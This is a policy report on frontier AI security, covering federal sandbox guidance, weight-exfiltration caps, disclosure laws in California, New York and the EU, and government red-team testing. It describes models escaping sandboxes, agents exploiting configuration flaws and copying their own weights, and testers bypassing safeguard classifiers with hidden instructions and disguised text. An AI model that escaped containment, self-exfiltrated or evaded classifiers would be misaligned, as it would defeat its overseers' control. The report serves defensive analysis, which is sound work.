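NIST has two projects of its own. In August 2025 it proposed a set of control overlays, which give specific security controls for AI and are based on the same catalogue that the SL5 Task Force later used. The proposed overlays cover several uses, including chat assistants and agents, and one is for AI developers. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. The framework lists outcomes rather than specific controls, so a company could use the profile to set priorities and an overlay to carry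 them out.

Britain published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with thirteen principles covering a system from design to retirement. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code that April. Customers in any country can cite an ETSI document in their contracts, which gives the British principles a wider reach than a ministry's advice would have. But like the 2023 guidelines, both documents set a baseline for AI in general. The EU's code for general-purpose models is closer to RAND's approach, since it asks developers to state which attackers they intend to keep out.

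### The October 2026 guidance on test environments

The American document most directly relevant to frontier developers covers the closed environments, or sandboxes, in which they train and test models. Federal agencies published it on 16 October, after several companies' models escaped from their sandboxes over the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

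NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI", and refers to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

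It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. An agent tricked by a hacker's hidden instructions does not count, because someone did instruct it. The agencies also separate control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, which need not involve hacking and could be, for example, an unauthorised payment.

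Ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The technical controls come under preparation, and most are familiar from ordinary network security:

- Access: give an agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires.
- Isolation: use computing infrastructure once where possible, and restrict how agents communicate with each other.
- Network limits: where possible, allow connections only to listed destinations, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
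- Copying: find and restrict any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.
- Instructions: tell the agent clearly what the task covers and what is off limits.
- Stopping: decide in advance how to respond to particular events, automate the response, and be able to shut an agent down quickly.
- Testing: have people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them.

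The list rests on a less familiar assumption. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. Security teams usually design a test environment assuming that its contents will stay put unless an outsider interferes. Here they have to treat the agent inside as a capable intruder who has already got past the outer defenses.

The agencies also recommend that companies set criteria for judging how severe an incident is, run regular drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and partner with independent auditors. They ask companies to check and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it. According to Johnson, they also want senior executives to help decide, after a briefing on the risks, whether to pause or restart a project.

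One disputed point is how far AI should supervise AI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the guidance as a warning against this reliance. But the sentence quoted in support covers only the use of AI systems to attack a company's own controls, which it limits to cases where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Under a separate practice, companies should validate and secure their monitors, which would apply whether the monitor was a person or a model.

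The guidance has two weaknesses as a standard. First, it contains few tests that a company could fail. Its advice to use single-use infrastructure and list permitted destinations applies only "where possible", and the agencies have left a common severity scale for future work. Second, preparation is only one of the five stages. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reasonably presented the whole document as advice on handling incidents.

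Two days before the guidance came out, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. The agencies' text would need substantial rewriting before a regulator could enforce it. Attack methods and defences are also changing fast, so a rule with fixed details might be out of date within months.

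### From an aim to a rule: capping outbound traffic

The advice to restrict channels for copying model weights applies both to a thief and to a model trying to copy itself, since either would have to move a very large file off the company's systems.

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to test that protection at intervals the organisation chooses. It gives little detail on how to do this. The SL5 draft adds a requirement for hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that theft is slow even if nobody notices it, but the draft does not give a figure for the limit.

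Simple arithmetic can supply a standard, such as a cap on the speed of the connection through which a model's weights could be copied. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes about 4.4 hours, so someone could start in the evening and finish before the security team arrived in the morning. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days. A cap at that speed would give the company more than two weeks to detect the theft, though it would not prevent it.

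A checkable rule might then read as follows:

1. The company keeps every copy of the weights inside a listed enclave.
2. Hardware limits the combined outbound traffic from all enclaves to 10 megabits per second at every moment.
3. Two people from different teams must approve any change to the limit, and the equipment records it.
4. Every three months the company stages a mock theft, which its security team must detect and stop within seven days.

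The first three items prescribe measures, and the fourth specifies an outcome. A long delay doesn't help a company that isn't watching, so the drill tests whether the extra time is useful.

An auditor would start by comparing the network diagram with the actual cables, including the links for backup and maintenance. The auditor would then send a large dummy file through every exit at once and measure the total speed. They would also try to raise the limit on that speed with only one person's approval, search for stray copies of the weights on test machines and old drives, and run a mock theft without telling the security team.

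Without those checks, a company could satisfy a loosely worded cap on paper. If the limit applied to each connection separately, fifty connections could carry 500 megabits per second, enough to send out the weights in about nine hours. If the limit were a monthly average, the company could send out 3.2 terabytes in a month, including 2 in a single night. Alerts might go to a mailbox that nobody reads. In each case, an executive could truthfully sign a statement that the company caps its traffic at 10 megabits per second.

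Even an honest company could get the figure wrong. A thief might accept a compressed, slightly less accurate copy of the model. If compression cut the file to a quarter of its size, the thief could finish copying it out in about 4.6 days, before the seven-day deadline for catching the mock theft.

The cap is also much more practical in a research laboratory than in a business with many customers. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words of English every second. But a service that writes a trillion words a day sends out about 6 terabytes of text, and any limit high enough to allow that would also allow someone to copy the weights out in eight hours. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues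 accept that their version works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and that companies need other controls where it isn't.

A better rule would set a minimum time for transferring the model out and calculate the speed limit from that. It could require that transferring the smallest useful copy take at least twice as long as the security team is allowed for catching a mock theft. With a compressed copy of half a terabyte and a seven-day deadline, the limit would be about 3.3 megabits per second. If the company later trained a larger model or got faster at catching thefts, it could raise the limit without amending the standard.

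## Disclosing security practices to regulators and the public

A security standard does little for outsiders who cannot tell whether a company follows it. The easiest way for them to find out is for the company to describe its own security, either publicly or in confidence to an official. AI companies first promised some of this disclosure voluntarily. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of those promises into law, though they differ on who should see the details.

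### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They agreed to treat those weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The commitment on weights did not require them to report how they did this.

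In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text repeated the wording on model weights and went further on disclosure. The companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they managed severe risks, and to be open about how they put them into practice unless that would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They would share details they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

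Neither text set a level of protection, so a company could keep a promise to "invest" by spending very little. Seoul's division between a public account and a fuller confidential one proved more lasting, and the EU's rules also use it.

### Three sets of binding rules

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act establishes the duty to protect models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

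| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must say about security | How they approach protecting unreleased weights | In detail, how they handle protecting unreleased weights | Which attackers they aim to stop, and how |
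| What the regulator gets | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement on ownership and contacts | Full framework and a full report on each model |
| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets and details sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | From the public, sensitive details. From the regulator, almost nothing |
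| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |

The European column applies to a company that has signed the code. The hypothetical mid-sized developer is already subject to the European duties but would have none under either American law.

### California

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity is one of the ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, which covers sabotage as well as theft.

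The clause is narrow and does not mention algorithmic secrets, training data or customers' files. The law leaves "unreleased" undefined, although the natural reading includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. The definition covers how a company stores a model, so poor security can count as part of the risk. But a company whose only fear is that a rival will copy its product does not have to discuss that fear.

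SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A company with weak security could probably satisfy the clause if it described its practices accurately and did what it described. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law on similar grounds and calls for a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures.

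Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. They also publish a report with each new model. In it, large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, state how far outside evaluators took part, and list other steps they took under the framework. Those steps could include security measures, but the law does not require developers to publish the results of any security test. Developers below the revenue threshold publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

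Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They may well cover the risk of a model getting around its controls, but the law does not require a company to send the office an unredacted framework.

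A company that removes details from its published documents must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. State officials therefore start with the same edited text as everyone else for most questions about how a company guards its weights.

### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced almost all of the text with a version modelled on California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the earlier bill because it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. The amended law drops that general standard and instead requires companies to disclose a description of their protections and follow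 it.

The operative clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is nearly identical to California's, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it secures unreleased weights. Nobody yet knows how much detail that means, because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It permits the same redactions as California's, so a company could write a detailed account and then black out much of it on cybersecurity grounds.

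New York's regulator has broader power to request information. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The law lists only administrative items for the statement: the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. But the office can require other information in the statement and write rules that call for further reports or require companies to submit their frameworks.

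The department has regulated the cybersecurity of financial firms for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that it may seek a similar leading role in AI. California's law is less flexible because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of who is covered, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to adopt them.

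### The European code and its security goal

The EU AI Act's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a commitment to publish information about how providers protect their models. Article 55 of the Act does not require this. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must reflect what the company's models can do now and what the company expects them to do later. It must include insiders and "non-state external threats", meaning well-funded professional teams much like the crime syndicates in RAND's SL3.

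The code leaves protection against foreign intelligence services to the company's judgement, since a signatory must plan for attackers the code doesn't name only if it expects them. But its definition of insiders is unusually broad, covering senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company.

An appendix lists the expected measures. A company should keep a register of every device and location that holds its weights, encrypt stored copies, run background checks on people who could access the weights, and isolate its models so that they cannot copy themselves. It may use a different measure that achieves the same objective. A signatory therefore cannot comply just by describing its existing practices, as a company in California might.

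The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The hypothetical mid-sized developer might therefore be exempt from this part of the code.

Signatories send their framework to the Commission's AI Office, unredacted, within five working days of approving it. By the time a model goes on the market, they normally also send a report that covers:

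- the security goal;
- every security measure in place, and how the measures meet the goal;
- how far those measures follow standards or guidance such as RAND's 2024 report;
- the reasons for any departure from the measures in the appendix;
- any reports from outside security reviews that confidentiality agreements allow them to share.

They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a better model is about to replace the current one.

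The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. On paper, the European regulator learns far more about a company's security than the Californian regulator does, but the European public may learn less than the public in California.

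*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Euronews, 2025). Companies that haven't signed the code must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, but they have to prove it another way.

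The experts who led the drafting of Europe's security chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold of 10²⁶ may instead become too high to catch dangerous models as algorithms improve.

### Delays, amendments and federal pre-emption

The Commission could enforce Europe's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not delay these rules further. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that the postponements concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category with its own rules.

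The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines. According to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a complaint if they think the developer falls short on cybersecurity. Such complaints could alert the office to weak security without an inspection.

The state laws in the United States may not last. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The president cannot repeal state laws, so overriding them would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

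Congress has considered overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan House draft would do so for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although the new Congress could still agree on a federal standard. If that standard replaced the state laws without requiring disclosure, American companies would again describe their security only voluntarily.

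### What a reader can learn from two frameworks

Published frameworks vary in how much a careful reader can learn from them. In 2025, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind stated how well they would guard a model that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) said the company should be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the model's weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security controls generally in line with RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2).

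Google DeepMind's sentence is easier to interpret because it refers to a public scale, on which SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional. Anthropic's phrase "most attackers" is hard to interpret without the definitions in its policy, which included organised criminals but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic therefore appears to have aimed higher, somewhere near SL3. In these sentences, neither company promised to stop a determined intelligence service.

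Readers cannot check from either document whether the protection exists. They do not learn how many employees can access the weights, whether an old copy remains on a forgotten server, or how the last simulated attack ended. "Generally in line" could also mean that a few controls are missing.

The documents let readers see when a company changes a promise. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied this standard to a model, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This was a substantial exception, since insiders are among the most likely thieves. Outsiders noticed the change because both versions of the policy were public.

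### How much detail to disclose

Supporters of disclosure hope that it will let people compare companies, put pressure on the laggards and make lying risky.

Companies' practices can already be compared to some extent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in a draft of the European code with what leading companies had voluntarily committed to or put in practice. Such comparisons depend on companies describing their practices in writing. They would be easier if all companies answered the same questions, but the American laws list topics and leave the format open.

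AI companies face less reputational pressure over security than companies in many other industries. Business customers care a good deal about the safety of their own files, but they have less reason to care about the theft of model weights, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Journalists, investors and employees may take more interest, but they need disclosures clear enough to show which companies have worse security.

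Security disclosures are more credible because lying in them carries legal risk. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Enforcement depends on someone discovering that a statement was false, perhaps through a breach or from an employee. California and the EU provide channels for people inside the industry to report problems.

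Liability also gives lawyers a reason to keep the text vague. A claim to use "industry-leading safeguards" is almost impossible to prove false, while a claim that every copy of the weights is on a registered server becomes false as soon as someone finds a copy elsewhere. Because a company must follow its own framework, each precise promise creates another way to break the law, so a cautious company will promise less. The duty to justify changes within 30 days makes it embarrassing to weaken a promise, but does nothing about a company that promised little in the first place. To address that, a law needs a minimum standard, or at least a list of expected measures like the one in the European code.

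Companies also object that disclosure helps attackers. Whether it does depends on the detail. Suppose a developer limits how fast data can leave its servers, so that copying its smallest useful model would take 14 days, and its security team has to catch a mock theft within seven. It could describe this in several ways:

- "We have strong controls against the theft of our models." Almost any company could say this, and it tells the public nothing.
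- "Copying a model would take at least twice as long as we allow for detecting a theft, and an outside firm confirmed this in March." A reader can compare this with a rival's figure, and it would be a false statement if no test had taken place. A thief learns little beyond the existence of a limit.
- "Our limit is 3.3 megabits per second, and an alarm goes off at 80 per cent of it." A thief could stay just under the alarm and finish in about 17 and a half days.

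The second version seems fit to publish, but the third does not. The European security goal could also be published with little risk. It would show which attackers a company is trying to stop, but not how. Well-equipped intelligence services probably have a fair idea of the goal already.

CSET recommends this kind of division for AI risks in general. It wants companies to publish enough supporting evidence for outside experts to judge the companies' risk management for themselves, while a government body such as CAISI handles the more sensitive material. It also warns that too much government secrecy would make it harder for the public to respond and could breed mistrust abroad.

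Confidential reporting answers much of the objection that disclosure helps attackers, but it depends on the officials who read the reports. The European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter had called for 100. If 5 to 15 providers each update one report twice a year, the unit would receive 10 to 30 updates annually, plus reports on new models. Thirty-six people can read that many documents, but judging whether a data centre's defences would hold takes a different skill, and governments compete with the companies they regulate to hire people who have it.

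A regulator that collects such reports also becomes a target, because a single break-in could reveal the defences of most leading AI companies. The code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for model reports, but the office must then protect the reports it stores roughly as well as the companies do.

Even an unredacted report is the company's own account. The requirement to attach available reports from outside security reviews is therefore one of the more useful parts of the European code, because it gives the AI Office evidence that somebody else has checked the company's security. But the code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgement first.

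## Reviewing and testing a company's security

A company's honest description of its security can still be wrong, because the people who wrote it may not know about a forgotten server or an alarm that nobody answers. In a security review, people from outside the company or from a separate team within it look for such problems by comparing the description with the real systems and then, usually, trying to break in.

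### How a security review runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a criminal gang could steal its newest model. A thorough review would have eight steps:

1. Agree the scope and the attacker. The company and the reviewers write down which systems to examine and whose methods to imitate. The scope here should include every machine that holds the weights, the backups, the offices and the cloud provider's part of the network. Permission has to be in writing, since breaking into a computer without it is a crime.
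2. Grant access. The company hands over network diagrams, test accounts and the names of people to ask. Reviewers who start with nothing may spend weeks learning what any employee already knows.
3. Inspect documents. Reviewers read the device register, the list of people with access, activity logs and reports of past incidents. They also interview engineers, whose habits may differ from the policy.
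4. Test controls. Reviewers try the protections one at a time. Does the account of somebody who left in March still work? Can an engineer copy a large file to a removable drive?
5. Attack with permission. Testers combine whatever weaknesses they have found to reach an agreed target, usually a dummy file, so that the real weights never move. A few managers know the date and can call a halt, but the security team does not.
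6. Report. The reviewers describe each weakness, how serious it is and how to reproduce it.
7. Fix. The company gives each repair an owner and a deadline. If a repair will take months, it needs a stopgap, such as disconnecting the affected machine.
8. Retest. The reviewers repeat the attack and try variations on it, because a repair may block only the exact route in the report.

The scope is the easiest part of a security review to get wrong or to rig. A developer might submit the servers that answer customers' questions and leave out the research cluster, which holds copies of the same weights and which far more people can log in to. A clean report on the servers would be accurate but nearly worthless, because the weights could still be stolen from the cluster. The choice of which attacker to imitate matters just as much. Testers who imitate RAND's SL2 attacker cannot show that the company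 would keep out the professional criminal gang described in SL3. A regulator should therefore ask what the review covered, which attacker the testers imitated and which findings are still unresolved before reading the conclusions.

### What each kind of check can catch

Few regulators could put every company through all eight steps every year. Most rely on some mixture of four cheaper or narrower checks.

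| Check | Who does it | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The company, over an executive's signature | Gaps that staff know about but nobody has raised | Honest mistakes, and lies |
| Outside audit | An independent firm | Differences between policy and practice | Rare faults, and new methods of attack |
| Government penetration test | An agency's own hackers | Routes that combine several weaknesses | Routes the testers didn't try, and later changes |
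| Continuous monitoring | Software, with people to answer its alerts | Changes since the last check, and unusual copying | Machines without sensors, and staff who can switch the sensors off |

An attestation costs the least. It gives the public no new evidence, but an executive who faces penalties for a false statement has a reason to ask hard questions before signing.

Auditors look at evidence for themselves, though usually only at a sample. If one of a company's 500 servers is badly configured and an auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent. With ten bad servers, the chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent. So an audit is much better at detecting widespread sloppiness than a single mistake. A server that everyone has forgotten won't be on the list the auditor samples from. The company also normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired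 again.

A successful penetration test proves that a weakness exists, but how reassuring an unsuccessful one is depends on the testers' skill. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some route to the model weights exists. If the testers would find it 30 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 41 per cent. If they would find it 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. This is the best argument for using government hackers, who know techniques from intelligence work that private testers may never have seen. However, there are few of them, and an agency such as the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a company with many customers abroad might not want to give it a list of weaknesses. Some financial regulators avoid part of this problem by supervising tests that private firms carry out on banks.

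Continuous monitoring compensates for other evidence going out of date. If a company audits once a year and faults appear at random times, a fault will last six months on average before the next audit begins. Monitoring software can flag the fault within minutes if someone has set it to check for that kind of fault, but someone still has to read the alert.

Attestation and a yearly audit would show whether a frontier developer had basic security in place, but they would provide little evidence of whether it could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. To find that out, the developer would need monitoring and repeated attacks by very good testers. Governments have so far put most of their testing effort elsewhere.

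### What government testers have examined

American officials began testing frontier models in August 2024 under agreements that CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave CAISI access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that other frontier companies had no such agreement.

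In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments. Meta still had not joined, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described pressure on the company in June to submit its models as its rivals did.

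Those assessments are model evaluations, not security reviews, so forty of them would not reveal how many employees can copy the weights.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with more staff and a longer public record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of more than 30 models. The institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the work was getting harder. Finding a general method of extracting biological-weapons help took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. These figures concern protection against misuse by customers, which a company can improve without making its model weights harder to steal.

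### The 2025 tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their joint work with CAISI and UK AISI. They contain the best public detail on what happens when government testers get deep access to an AI company's product.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July. The product browses the web and carries out tasks for a user on a virtual computer. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how OpenAI had built it, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used these to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

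CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections would block any attack that used them. They then combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. A tester who checked each control separately might well have rated both flaws as harmless, and a conventional security tester might not have thought to attack the model, so CAISI needed people skilled in both software security and attacking AI models.

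UK AISI worked on a different problem at OpenAI. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- versions of its models without the usual refusals;
- its internal rules on what the safeguards should block;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
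- the option of having particular protections switched off, so that testers could examine the others in isolation.

The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and further training its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

At Anthropic, both institutes attacked similar classifiers, which screen what goes into and comes out of Claude models. Anthropic gave them several prototypes, from unprotected models to fully protected ones, along with documentation and the classifiers' live scores, which showed how close each attempt came to triggering an alarm. The testers got past the filters using hidden instructions, disguised text and software that automatically refined failed attempts. Anthropic repaired individual flaws, but after one attack worked across many kinds of request,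 it redesigned part of the safeguard system.

The companies chose what to publish, and the one-day repair time applies only to the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, with no comparable figure for the rest of the work. Still, the testing was useful because it found specific flaws that OpenAI had apparently missed.

The ChatGPT Agent test comes close to a security review of one product, because it protected customers' accounts from intruders. The work on classifiers made misuse harder. Neither covered the places where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their model weights, or the staff who can access the weights.

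### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made pre-release testing more formal. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process for deciding which models need attention and a voluntary framework for examining them.

The decision depends on classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. Officials set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Agencies can share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model passed the threshold without learning how the agency measured it.

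Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days from the planned release to trusted partners, which could come well before the public gets the model. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

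The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements govern how officials handle the model while they have access to it, but the order does not specify what they are. They could, for instance, require an agency to keep a register of everyone who uses the model or to keep its findings from the developer's competitors. The order also does not specify how well the developer must guard the model before, during or after the 30 days.

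Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, including frontier models. An agency could not cite Section 3 to stop a company from releasing a model that the company had declined to submit. The clause does not limit powers under other laws, and later that June the administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

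### The framework of August 2026

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told reporters that it had been completed on time but would not describe its contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported the confirmation, without further detail. Officials presented the framework to industry at the White House on 4 August, and three people familiar with the talks said there were no plans to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

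Even the companies had to rely partly on memory for what the document said. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they had seen a draft and sent back edits, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the document at the August meeting.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the guests. Google also attended. It is less certain whether they all agreed to take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreements afterwards (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, Campus Technology, 2026), and no list of signatories has appeared. The companies may have agreed in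 principle without promising to submit any particular model.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition is also broader than the order's, which ties the term to cyber capabilities alone.

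Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, instead of early versions.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering including open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Leaving them out makes some sense if the worry is theft, since nobody needs to steal what the developer gives away. It makes less sense if the worry is misuse, because criminals could get an open model with strong hacking skills on the day of release, and the developer could not withdraw it. Even if the framework included open models, the leading Chinese ones would escape it, because it is a voluntary American scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes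 a source who said that American companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies had agreed, and it was unclear from his remarks whether the programme was fully running (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Some companies were already cooperating outside the programme. Forlini lists work with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google's early release of a cybersecurity model to the government later that month.

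### Whether the framework tests a company's defences

Officials evaluate the model that a developer brings to them. Nothing that has leaked about the framework suggests that they will also inspect the developer's data centres, audit its access lists or try to steal its weights.

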